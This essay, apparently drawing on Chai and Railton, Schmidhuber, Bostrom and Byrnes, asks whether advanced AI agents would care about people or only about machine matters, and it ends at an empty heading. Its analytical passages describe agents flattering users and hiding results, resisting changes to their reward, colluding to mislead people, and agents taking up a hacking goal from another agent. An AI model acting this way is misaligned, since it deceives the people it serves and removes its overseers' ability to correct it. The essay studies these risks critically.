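# Whether advanced AI agents' goals would be about people or about a machine-only domain

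## What it means for a machine's goals to be about people

AI companies now build systems that browse the web, write and run code, and carry a project through many steps without a person approving each one. Researchers disagree about what such systems would pursue if they became far more capable than humans. The systems might care about people, or at least find good reasons to deal with them fairly. Or they might pursue goals that don't involve people, such as proofs, test scores, computation or dealings with other machines. Most of the debate's vocabulary comes from philosophy and economics, and some of the disagreement arises because people use the same name for different questions.

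### Agents and their goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) counts something as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. For example, a driver who sees someone walking straight up to a crosswalk does better to infer that the person wants to cross than to calculate where each leg movement will put them. This test gives no sharp threshold, and the same object can pass it in one situation and fail it in another. It is useful to describe a walking robot as pursuing goals while it is running, but not when someone is recycling it for scrap metal.

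The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton also treat agency as a matter of degree. Their paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) lists seven capacities that an agent can have more or less of: representing its surroundings, having goals, assigning expected values to its possible actions, choosing among them, planning and monitoring itself over time, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to settle on a reef scores low, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that they are agents.

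*Math for AI safety* (2026) recommends treating AI agents with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Some people object that software has no goals and that the goal belongs to whoever operates it, and the paper accepts this for calculators and compilers. Its example for AI agents is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, which they got from another AI agent and not from any human. This doesn't require the agents to feel anything, since "wants" and "cares" are shorthand here for what a system steers toward. Under an informal test in Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so an agent that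 ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has that as one of its goals.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. For example, nearly everyone who files a tax return does so to avoid the trouble that follows from not filing, and would stop if that trouble went away. Final goals don't lapse in this way, which is why the debate is mostly about them.

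A human-oriented goal is a final goal about people's welfare, wishes, approval or company. A machine-only domain is a set of things other than people that a goal can be about, such as computations, proofs, test scores or other machines. A goal's origin doesn't determine which kind it is. Chai and Railton note that humans still specify most AI agents' end goals and leave the agents to work out sub-goals and plans. But a person who tells an agent to raise a program's score on a test has given it a goal that isn't about people.

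### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument against assuming that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to care about the things that thoughtful humans care about. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he imagines an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Another calculates the decimal places of pi forever, and a third maximizes the number of paperclips that will ever exist. He thinks goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than a human-like set of values.

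The orthogonality thesis, which generalizes from such cases, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" refers to a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, and a possible agent at more or less every point. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The search for a good plan can serve any goal, so getting better at the search doesn't change the goal.

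Because it uses this narrow sense of intelligence, the thesis doesn't depend on settling many questions in moral philosophy. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a pleasure-seeker who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Likewise, there might be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a machine could be excellent at planning without being able to understand them that way.

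The thesis needs some exceptions. Bostrom points out that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent can't function, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time. The remaining claim is that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal. Anyone who denies even this has to name a goal for which no efficient real-world algorithm is possible, and hold that a determined society with a million years and vast resources would still fail to build one.

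The thesis is a claim about possibility, though people often cite it as a forecast. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates it more carefully, saying that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare. The thesis doesn't establish how likely a given kind of training is to produce any particular goal.

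*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the paperclip story is highly unrealistic because it treats intelligence and values as entirely separate, whereas perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with an organism's needs, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This seems right about organisms, and Bostrom similarly says that an evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, and that a social one might care about its reputation. But he points out that an artificial mind need not share that history. Even if the objection holds for machines, so that every intelligent machine has values of some sort, those values might concern its own upkeep, and it would take a further argument to show that they would concern people.

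### Three questions that come apart

Someone who asks whether advanced AI would be friendly may be asking what its final goal is about, whom it would cooperate with, or whose resources it would need. The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others.

A goal can be about people and still be bad for them. Korinek and Balwit describe a recommendation system that maximizes how much time and attention users give to a social network. The goal refers to people and the system achieves it, but political polarization rises sharply. The operator knows this and changes nothing. They therefore distinguish direct alignment, in which a system's goals fit those of its operator, from social alignment, in which its goals fit those of society and take account of everyone the system affects.

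An agent's capability also doesn't determine whether it cooperates. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) observe in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that AI research mostly develops agents that treat the world as a fixed, external source of feedback. An agent can become very good at tasks in such a world without having to deal with anyone.

Suppose an AI agent's only final goal is to prove as many new theorems as it can.

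If an agent wants only to prove new theorems, its goal is about proofs and doesn't involve people. It would consider itself just as successful if every mathematician retired. An agent that wanted mathematicians to *understand* new theorems would have a human-oriented goal, even though the two agents might write the same pages for years.

The theorem-prover still has good reason to cooperate with people, who operate the power stations, repair the lines and make the chips it needs. It might solve engineering problems for a power company in return for electricity, and keep every promise because a blackout would stop it from proving theorems. This could look like goodwill. Korinek and Balwit point out that an agent's goals can be inferred from its actions, but their claim is about a *given* environment with fully specified goals. Where people control the electricity supply, an agent that is fond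 of its customers and one that merely depends on them may behave identically.

A goal that is about people and a goal that only requires dealing with them lead to different behavior when circumstances change. Bostrom's example is a pi-calculator that cooperates only as long as it expects cooperation to yield more digits than destroying the human species would. Armstrong adds, in a footnote, that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once it no longer served the AI's purpose. Even a small change could be enough. If another AI system took over the power station, the theorem-prover would deal with that system instead of with people, without any change in anyone's goals.

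An agent can depend on people for electricity without competing with them for it. Suppose a station produces 100 megawatts, a nearby town uses 60, and the theorem-proving agent uses 30. There is enough for both. If the agent then finds that doubling its consumption would produce more theorems, it and the town together will want 120 megawatts, 20 more than the station produces, and someone will have to go without. The agent could get its extra power lawfully, by outbidding households, but it would still be competing with people.

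Finally, if the theorem-prover builds its own solar plant, it no longer depends on anyone and has less reason to cooperate. It may still compete with people, since the panels need land and sunlight that people also use. Nate Soares, who argues that indifferent machines would be deadly, describes an extreme case in *But why would the AI kill us*, in which a machine that captured the sun's energy would kill people without touching them, because the Earth would freeze. How far a theorem-prover would go in that direction depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

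### The possible outcomes

Putting the answers together gives five broad possibilities.

| Possibility | What the final goal is about | How people fare | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for people | People's welfare or wishes | Well, if the agent is right about what is good for them | An agent that wants patients to recover |
| Cooperation with people for the agent's own ends | Possibly anything | Well, while the dealings pay | The theorem-prover working for a power company |
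| Machine-only goals that leave people alone | Proofs, scores, other machines | Much as before | The theorem-prover on spare power |
| Machine-only goals that harm people as a side effect | Proofs, scores, other machines | Badly, with no ill will on the agent's part | The theorem-prover taking the town's power |
| Hostile or distorted goals about people | People | Badly, because of what the agent wants from them | An agent that wants to hurt someone, or to hold their attention at any cost |

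The three theorem-prover rows can describe one agent at different times. It might trade with people at first, then ignore them, and finally crowd them out, while wanting only theorems the whole time. An agent's good conduct toward people in one period is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat them in the next, unless one knows why it behaved well.

Goals about people can also be hostile or distorted, which is easy to forget because discussions of AI tend to set care against indifference. The orthogonality thesis permits hostile goals as readily as kind ones. Armstrong notes that humanity has produced both religious saints and serial killers, and argues that if even one human ever had a goal, people who could build a human-level AI could build one with that goal. Distorted goals are the more ordinary case. Chai and Railton recall that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT release after a change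 that seemed intended to make its answers more agreeable and supportive made them increasingly sycophantic and less useful. They caution that a chatbot's supportiveness is a shallow simulation, so the episode may not show a final goal. It does show how approval can replace welfare as the target when designers try to make a system serve people and get it slightly wrong.

There are three main positions on which of these outcomes to expect. Chai and Railton hold that AI agents in general, like humans, will want the freedom, security and resources they need to pursue their goals, and so will share with humans an interest in common rules against coercion and deception, much as social contract theory supposes for people. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicts in *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consultancy BCG, that superintelligent AIs will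 be interested mostly in one another and will have no more reason to kill humans than humans have to kill ants. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky hold in the online *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. In their view, people would die "as a side effect" of machines using the world's resources, as Soares put it on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

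Schmidhuber's view is more complicated than the ant comparison suggests. The headline of a 2017 article in The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, attributes to him the prediction that machines will take a strong interest in humans. Still, in the BCG interview he largely agrees with Soares about what the machines' goals would be about, and they disagree about resources. Chai and Railton's argument is about cooperation and could succeed even if no machine ever had a goal about people.

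## The case that capable agents would cooperate with people

The theorem-proving agent keeps its promises to the power company because a blackout would stop its work. That gives it a reason to treat one supplier well for as long as it needs that supplier. In his 2022 Uehiro lectures at Oxford and his working paper with Chai, updated in July 2026, Railton has looked for a reason that would apply to many more agents and last longer. He draws on social contract theory, in which Thomas Hobbes and later philosophers tried to explain why people who care little about one another would still accept common rules.

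### Why agents with different goals might want the same rules

The argument starts from a claim close to instrumental convergence, that an agent with almost any goal will want resources, security and freedom from interference. Chai and Railton add that exactly what each agent wants depends on its reward function, the measure of success that shapes its behaviour. An agent whose only goal was to shut itself down within the hour, for instance, wouldn't care much about its long-term security.

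Other agents can take these things away by force or by lying. If someone sells the theorem-prover chips that don't exist, it is as badly off as if they had stolen its money. So the theorem-prover and the other agents all do better if none of them coerces or deceives the others. Each gives up what it could have gained by cheating and gets some protection in return. The rules Chai and Railton have in mind forbid unilateral harm, coercion, deception and breaking agreements, and they favour reciprocity, basic rights and the protection of vital resources. These rules don't refer to an agent's ultimate goals, so a theorem-prover and a hospital could both want them.

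Chai and Railton point out that a superintelligence that dominated everyone else, monopolized resources and distorted the information others receive would threaten other AI agents, and not only humans as people usually imagine. A theorem-prover, for example, couldn't prove much if another machine had taken all the chips. The other AI agents would therefore want to prevent such domination and protect the rules that make it harder. In his lectures, Railton takes from Rousseau the idea that a common enemy gives very different parties a common interest. He also doubts that a highly intelligent agent would want to dominate at all, because it could achieve more by drawing on what others can offer.

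If all this is right, people and AI agents have reason to uphold the same rules, whether or not either side cares about the other.

### Why the agents don't need feelings

Railton argues that a machine can have interests even though nobody knows whether it feels anything. He gives the example of a college that owns oil stocks. The head of the college and everyone on the board would personally like to sell them, but selling would reduce the college's income. If the head sold them anyway, donors could sue, and judges would have to decide what was in the college's interest, which they could do without supposing that the college is conscious. In the same sense, something is in an AI agent's interest if it improves the agent's position relative to its goals. Game theory, the mathematical study of how agents' choices affect one another, requires only this sense of interest.

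Chai and Railton make a similar point about rules by treating corporations as artificial agents. A corporation can outlive all its members, own property that none of them owns, and stay politically neutral when they all have strong views. Courts can fine it and governments can break it up. Lawmakers regulate corporations without assuming they have a single mind or feel guilt. For regulation to work, a corporation only has to pursue goals, follow or break rules, and do better or worse as a result. An AI agent could meet these conditions too. Limiting its access to resources would set back its goals, and an agent that learns from setbacks would have a reason to behave differently next time.

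The comparison with corporations supports the claim that rules can govern agents without feelings. It is less helpful on whether AI agents would accept rules that protect people. People run corporations, work for them, buy from them, and staff the courts that fine them. A corporation that ignored human law would soon lose its bank account and its employees, whereas a sufficiently capable AI agent might need neither.

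### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Even if every agent gains from common rules, each may gain more by breaking them while the others comply. The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI agents can each send the other useful data (cooperate) or withhold it (defect). In Railton's version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The usual way to complete the example is to give the defector 5 and the cooperator 0 when only one defects.

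| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 3 for each | 0 for the first, 5 for the second |
| First agent defects | 5 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 for each |

If the agents play only once, each does better by defecting. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. They therefore both defect and get a total of 2, when they could have had 6 by cooperating.

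Things can change if they expect to meet again. Let δ be the weight that an agent gives to the next round compared with this one, so that a payoff two rounds away counts for δ², and so on. Suppose that each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. An agent that always cooperates gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

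5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. For example, if δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. If δ is 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so the agent defects.

The weight δ reflects both the agent's patience and its chance of meeting the same partner again. A perfectly patient agent will still defect if there is only a 40% chance of another round. This could matter a lot for AI agents, since many of them do a single job for a stranger and then stop running.

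The result also depends on the agents not knowing which round will be the last. If they know, neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round. Both can foresee this, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Another assumption is that agents can recognize each other and tell who defected. Chai and Railton acknowledge that this will be hard. The agent driving a car may be a program that runs partly in the cloud, a single process may use several agents, and developers continually update and replace their systems. Someone who wants to retaliate against an agent that cheated may be unable to find it, or may find that a new version has replaced it.

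Reputation can make up for some of this. Passengers and drivers on ride services rate each other, so a passenger who behaves badly can have trouble getting a ride even from drivers he has never met. Railton thinks autonomous vehicles would be good at sharing such ratings. They would also have an interest in catching false ones, since the system helps them only if it is accurate. But ratings, like memories, are useful only if others can identify the agent they describe.

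Finally, the victim has to be able to retaliate. Railton describes how Californian drivers learned that they could cut in front of a Waymo, an easily recognized self-driving car, because it would stop and wait. The humans defected in this case because they faced no retaliation, and Railton says the cars had to become more assertive before people stopped taking advantage of them. He says Hobbes's rules apply among agents of roughly equal power, and people may not always have that equality with AI.

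### Where the willingness to cooperate comes from

The calculation shows that cooperation can last once it has started, but not that it will start, since two agents that always defect are also doing the best they can against each other. Railton thinks purely self-interested agents would get stuck in mutual defection. This is more pessimistic than the mathematics requires, because two selfish agents can cooperate from the beginning if there is no known last round and each expects the other to cooperate. But they would need some reason to expect that.

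Railton finds an answer in Hobbes, whose first law of nature is to seek peace when there is hope of getting it. An agent that cooperates first, with no guarantee that the other will too, risks a payoff of 0, which makes its offer believable. The other agent, having received a benefit it gave nothing for, should make sure the giver has no cause to regret it. If one agent defects and later wants to cooperate again, the other should forgive it and look to future gains instead of taking revenge. Railton calls agents that behave this way reasonable, rather than merely self-interested.

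One of his examples is a Y-shaped junction where neither of two autonomous cars has priority. If both refuse to go second, neither can get through. A car that gives way loses a few seconds and may never meet the other one again, so it can't expect that car to return the favour. But if most cars give way when it makes sense, they all get home sooner.

People often behave in this way. Researchers ran economic games in fifteen small-scale societies, with stakes that could amount to a day's wages. In one game, a player could keep a pot of money or share it with a stranger, and there was no society in which people kept everything. In another, the second player could reject the first player's offer, which left both with nothing. People turned down low offers in almost every society, even though accepting would have made them richer.

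Railton attributes this to many overlapping dispositions. People help strangers, return favours, contribute to shared efforts without expecting anything specific back, worry about what others think of them, and punish unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off. Any one of these might fail in a given situation, so he compares the overlap to the redundancy engineers build into systems for safety. He recommends giving AI agents a reward function with as many of these features as possible, instead of one that covers only the task. Regulators could inspect and license agents on this basis. Some people would get around the rules, but a critical mass of certified agents might be enough for a trusting community.

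The lectures therefore say that agents with the right motives could cooperate and that people should build such agents, not that every capable agent will cooperate. The working paper goes further, saying that AI agents in general will want mutual restraint, but it also contains the main reason for doubt. Chai and Railton note that evolution favoured cooperative dispositions in humans and that AI agents have not gone through anything similar. They call the creation of many capable agents without such dispositions "a problem of unknown dimensions". Such an agent might want everyone else to keep the rules but break them itself whenever nobody would notice. How far training on human behaviour could give AI agents these dispositions is a separate question.

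### What learning experiments show

Chai and Railton cite research in which AI agents learned to coordinate, divide labour or manage shared resources, though no one had programmed in norms for doing so. A 2017 study modelled agents drawing on a common resource, like fishing boats sharing a lake. A 2019 study trained agents to play a simplified soccer game on a grid, and Railton reports that they learned to play as a team and did well against carefully hand-programmed opponents. He also mentions agents that started without a common language and developed one to share information. These experiments took place in small artificial worlds, and the agents had far less general ability than current systems.

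Railton describes work from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which agents could solve public goods problems so long as they placed some value on how well other players did.

Suppose four agents can each put 1 unit into a pot, which is doubled and divided equally among them. Someone who contributes 1 gets back 0.5, losing 0.5, while the other three gain 1.5 between them. A selfish agent won't contribute, even though all four would double their money if everyone did. An agent that values a unit going to someone else at least a third as much as a unit for itself will contribute, because a third of 1.5 is 0.5. But this only helps the players whose payoffs the agent counts. If three of the players are machines and one is a person, the designer has to decide whether the machines care about all the other players or only about other machines.

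The latest study that Chai and Railton cite for learned cooperation is Socioverse (2025), a social simulation that combines agents based on language models with a pool of 10 million real users. Because its language models stand in for people, it is weak evidence about what AI agents would do for their own ends. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents took up a goal that came from another agent, is more direct evidence that capable agents can act together, but it gives little reason to expect that they would treat people well.

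### A society of people and machines

Railton places more hope in a mixed society of people and AI agents than in any single well-behaved machine. He expects the first superintelligence to be a community of both working together, like the scientific community but much larger. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, both of Google, also treat intelligence as social in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*.

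Railton uses a result from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher and mathematician, to explain why such a community might make better decisions than one dominant machine. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, in a group of eleven about 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

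It matters a great deal that the errors are independent. Railton considers a superintelligence that splits itself into many agents to get the benefits of diversity, and replies that the agents would lack diversity because they would all descend from one model. Many AI agents today have the same problem because they are copies of a small number of models, and a thousand copies that make the same mistake are no better than one.

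He thinks this kind of diversity would be valuable even if the alternative were a benevolent superintelligence. If one had appeared in 1970 and used all its resources to promote well-being as experts then understood it, it would have built a world around the belief that homosexuality was a mental disorder. Society learned better because some gay people lived openly before most people approved, and others gradually changed their minds. A single system confident in its idea of the good might have prevented this.

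### Whether people would be parties to the agreement

The weakest step in the argument is the move from cooperation among AI agents to cooperation with people. AI agents that trade with each other have good reasons not to cheat each other, but they would have the same reasons if no people existed. Those reasons don't by themselves explain why an agreement among the agents would protect humans.

AI agents might cooperate with people partly because they share an enemy. Agents that feared domination by a superintelligence would want allies, and people currently control laws, money and power stations. But the agents would want human allies only as long as humans added something to the alliance. The agents could also defeat the superintelligence and then divide its resources among themselves.

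Human judgment might be another reason to include people. Railton argues that any finite system has blind spots, so AI agents could learn from people, just as people could learn from them. This is plausible where people and AI agents make different mistakes. It doesn't follow that people should have an equal say. If three independent AI agents are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right about 97% of the time. Adding two people who are right 55% of the time lowers this to about 93%. AI agents might want to consult people on some matters without giving them a vote.

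One of Railton's examples shows how cooperation among machines can hurt people. He imagines all the Teslas in a busy area sharing information about parking spaces and sending decoy signals to other motorists, who then have trouble parking. Railton replies that the public would stop trusting the cars and demand regulation, so the cars have an interest in not colluding. This argument works for parking because people can ban the cars, but it wouldn't work for agents that people could no longer regulate.

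Chai and Railton raise the problem themselves. They imagine people competing for especially capable AI assistants by offering them resources or some freedom from control. The assistants accumulate resources, make contracts and eventually operate without human supervision. They might then find that human practices get in the way of their goals, and work around people and their institutions. Chai and Railton ask whether autonomous agents might develop ways of working together that marginalize humans further, and they don't rule it out.

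They propose giving AI agents standing and a part in the decisions that affect them. They criticize current efforts to write constitutions for AI systems because humans write them entirely for humans. They doubt that highly capable agents would go on serving human purposes if people gave them no room to pursue their own, or would learn to respect people's rights if people insisted that the agents had none.

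Granting AI agents rights would give them a reason to work within human institutions as long as those institutions had something to offer them. It would also make people parties to the rules from the start, which is better than hoping to be included later. But it relies on the agents reciprocating good treatment. An agent with the motives that Railton wants designers to build in might do that, while a purely self-interested one would accept the rights and reconsider cooperating once it no longer needed people.

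Giving AI agents property and a role in government would also use up some of people's bargaining power, perhaps before anyone could tell which kind of agent they were dealing with. Chai and Railton would probably reply that this power won't last anyway, because they consider it wishful to expect people to control the development and use of highly capable agents indefinitely. They think people should start sharing decisions while people can still help set the terms.

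## The case that machines would mainly care about machine matters

Chai and Railton want to settle terms with AI agents while people still have something to offer them. Schmidhuber expects the most capable agents to eventually have very little to do with people, and he hopes to help build such machines. He has worked on neural networks since the 1980s, and his group's best-known invention, long short-term memory, brought speech recognition and translation to smartphones. According to Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), he became chief scientific advisor to a Tokyo company in September 2026 and will work there with a laboratory for AI that improves itself.

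### What Schmidhuber has said since 2011

In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, XiXiDu (2011) asked Schmidhuber whether researchers should learn to make AI provably friendly before they build general intelligence. Quoting one of his own papers, Schmidhuber replied that attempts to ensure that only friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". He expects that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for a self-improving AI that accepts any goal, many users will give it many different goals, some of which conflict with those of humans. Physics and the supply of resources will then determine which goals help AIs to multiply, and the survivors will define in hindsight which values were good.

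This is an argument about selection, and selection could favour either AIs that care about people or AIs that ignore them. Suppose two AI programs each earn 10% a year on what they own. One reinvests everything, and the other gives half its income to people. After fifty years the first has grown about 117-fold and the second about 11-fold. But if generosity attracts enough customers to raise the second program's earnings to 25%, it grows by 12.5% a year after its gifts and overtakes the first. Schmidhuber himself thinks that selection currently works in this second way. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he says that companies compete to sell products that buyers think are good for them, which creates a strong commercial bias toward good AI. The bias would last only as long as AIs needed human customers.

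The idea that machines would be interested in one another appears in his 2017 interviews but not in the 2011 exchange. He told BCG that beings are mostly interested in those who share their goals, because these are the ones they can collaborate or compete with. Politicians therefore watch other politicians, and frogs watch other frogs.

This seems a good reason to expect AIs to spend much of their time dealing with other AIs, but it isn't a good reason to expect their final goals to leave people out. A hospital manager may spend the whole day with other managers, suppliers and insurers and still be doing it for the patients. Likewise, an AI agent that wanted patients to recover might spend nearly all its time negotiating with other AI agents.

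The argument also assumes that there will be many AIs of similar ability. In a 2011 interview, Schmidhuber said it was highly probable that within a few decades an AI would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence in hours or days. One reader saw a contradiction, since the first AI to do this might take over before it had any peers. Another replied that this would depend on how fast the improvement was and on what the AI could do physically. Schmidhuber still expects many AIs. According to the podcast episode description in Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he dismisses a single, monolithic superintelligence as unrealistic and predicts intense competition and collaboration among AIs with varying goals.

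He has also said repeatedly that AIs will leave for space. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and most matter and energy lie elsewhere. As TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reported, he told a United Nations summit that an AI civilization would set its own goals and spread through the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, travelling by radio at the speed of light. (Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such machines would spare the Earth on their way out.)

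He told The Hindu in December 2017 that AIs will be "super interested in us" as long as they don't understand life and civilization, but more interested in their own kind in the long run. The newspaper's headline included only the first half. According to Teslarati, he made the second point when he tried to calm Elon Musk's fears, telling him that smarter AIs would at some point "lose interest in humans".

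His forecast has stayed much the same since 2017, though he now seems to put more weight on AIs' lasting interest in their origins. In the 2024 talk, he imagines a time when nearly all intelligence is artificial and AI scientists still want to know how they emerged from human civilization. The Metacast description adds that this fascination would motivate them to protect life. That stronger claim needs more support, because an AI interested in its origins might be content to study archives, as historians of Rome study people who died long ago.

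### Curiosity as compression progress

Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs will first study people and then move on comes from his work on artificial curiosity. His 1990 design has two neural networks, one that chooses actions and one that predicts their results. The predictor learns to reduce its errors, while the first network earns reward for those errors, so it looks for situations that the predictor can't yet predict well.

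An agent rewarded for its prediction errors could keep watching television static forever, because static never becomes predictable. Schmidhuber's later designs therefore reward *improvement* in prediction. In the notes to The Information Bottleneck's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), the hosts describe a controller that earns reward for running experiments that improve its own model of the world. They also report that he regards compression as the core of understanding.

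Data that can be predicted does not need to be stored, so better prediction allows better compression. A network trained on many faces can record a new one by storing only how it differs from a typical face. Someone who knows the law of gravity can record an apple's fall by noting where and when it started, instead of listing its position at every moment.

Let *h* be everything the agent has recorded so far. Let L_old(*h*) be the number of bits it needs to store *h* using its model from before a round of learning, and L_new(*h*) the number it needs afterwards. The curiosity reward is

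r = L_old(*h*) − L_new(*h*).

Both lengths refer to the same record, so the agent can't earn reward just by deleting old data or adding new data. Both also have to include the length of the model, because otherwise the agent could copy the whole record into its model and count that as understanding.

Suppose an agent has three records of 1,000 bits each. One covers the daily movements of people in a town, one covers television static, and one covers messages between automated trading programs. Each time the agent studies a record, it may find a shorter way to store it.

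| Record | Before study | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in a town | 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 400 | 390 |
| Television static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Trading programs | 1,000 | 900 | 750 | 500 | 300 |

The first round of studying the town earns 400, because the agent discovers rush hours and lunch breaks. The second earns 150. A third would earn only 50, while a first look at the trading programs would earn 100, so an agent that can estimate these gains switches to the programs. Studying static never earns anything. After four rounds the town still takes up 390 bits, but those bits record chance events, such as who missed a bus, and further study can't shorten them.

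The agent leaves the town because it has little left to learn there, not because it prefers machines. It will leave the trading programs too, once it understands them. People would hold its attention for longer if they kept producing new patterns that it could learn, and they do invent new slang, laws and businesses all the time. Schmidhuber's prediction therefore also requires that other AIs and the rest of the universe offer a very capable agent more to learn than people do. This is plausible if the other AIs are also becoming more complex, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

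The agent studied the town's people only as a source of data for its actual goal, a shorter record. Such an agent might close a bridge at rush hour to see what the drivers would do, if it expected to learn more that way than by watching them cross. An AI that is "super interested in us" could therefore be worse for people than one that has lost interest.

But curiosity needn't be an agent's only reward. Schmidhuber also gives his agents signals for pain and hunger, so that a robot learns to avoid obstacles and find its charging station. A designer could in principle add a reward for people's welfare, and their welfare would then still matter to the agent after it had nothing more to learn from them.

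An AI can set its own instrumental goals and still keep a final goal that someone gave it, and that final goal could be about people. This is easy to miss because Schmidhuber often says that the most capable AIs will "set themselves their own goals". He compares them to babies, who invent experiments to find out how the world works, and he thinks AIs without this freedom won't become as smart as those that have it. But a curious agent chooses only its experiments, while its designer chose the reward by which it judges them. Similarly, his Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, makes a change only after proving that the change is useful according to the goal it already has.

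### Learning without human data

Another reason to expect machine-only goals is that machines can become extremely capable without learning from people. In the 1990s, an IBM program learned backgammon by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating expert human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero started in 2017 with only the rules, and after three days of playing against itself it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero then used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

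AlphaZero starts with an untrained neural network. For each position, the network estimates how promising each legal move is and who will win. The program uses these estimates to explore several hundred possible continuations before each move, and this search usually finds a better move than the network alone would. When the game ends, the program scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It then adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the moves the search favored and to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, and since the program plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same rate. In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

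David Silver, who led this work at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), want to extend the approach beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI developers are running out of high-quality human data and that imitating people can't take a system much beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. Their examples include AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more.

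Silver and Sutton want agents to keep caring what people think. They suggest that a user could ask an agent to improve his fitness, and that a neural network could turn measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The user's feedback would then adjust the network. If the user complained of exhaustion, the network might give more weight to sleep and less to steps. A small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of independent learning. They add that people could correct a bad reward in time, so an agent making paperclips would get a new reward function once people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources.

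Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, replied within weeks in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argues that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would treat the user's feedback as one more thing to control. The fitness agent might find it easier to make the user report satisfaction, by flattering him or hiding a bad test result, than to make him healthy. It would also have a reason to stop people from changing its reward, since it would then get less of what it currently wants. Developers usually fix a misbehaving agent by watching what it does, adjusting the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to fail once the agent can hide its behavior or prevent the adjustment.

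Byrnes thinks people underestimate the problem because they compare such agents to other people, who mostly have innate social drives, or to current chatbots, whose kindness he attributes largely to imitation of human writing. An agent that learned mainly from its own experience would have neither source of kindness. He compares it to a capable sociopath, who is pleasant to others when that is useful. He doesn't think the problem is unsolvable, since some mechanism in human brains makes people care about one another, but nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would do the same for an AI.

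Byrnes's argument supports machine-only goals better than AlphaZero's success does, because it is about what the reward would teach the agent to want. His argument depends on how much of the agent's behaviour comes from reward rather than imitation, which developers can vary. The agent he describes also might not end up with a machine-only goal. If it wants the user's praise by any means, its goal is still about a person, though in a distorted way. The goal would no longer involve the user only if the agent came to care about the reward number itself.

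### What self-play shows about goals

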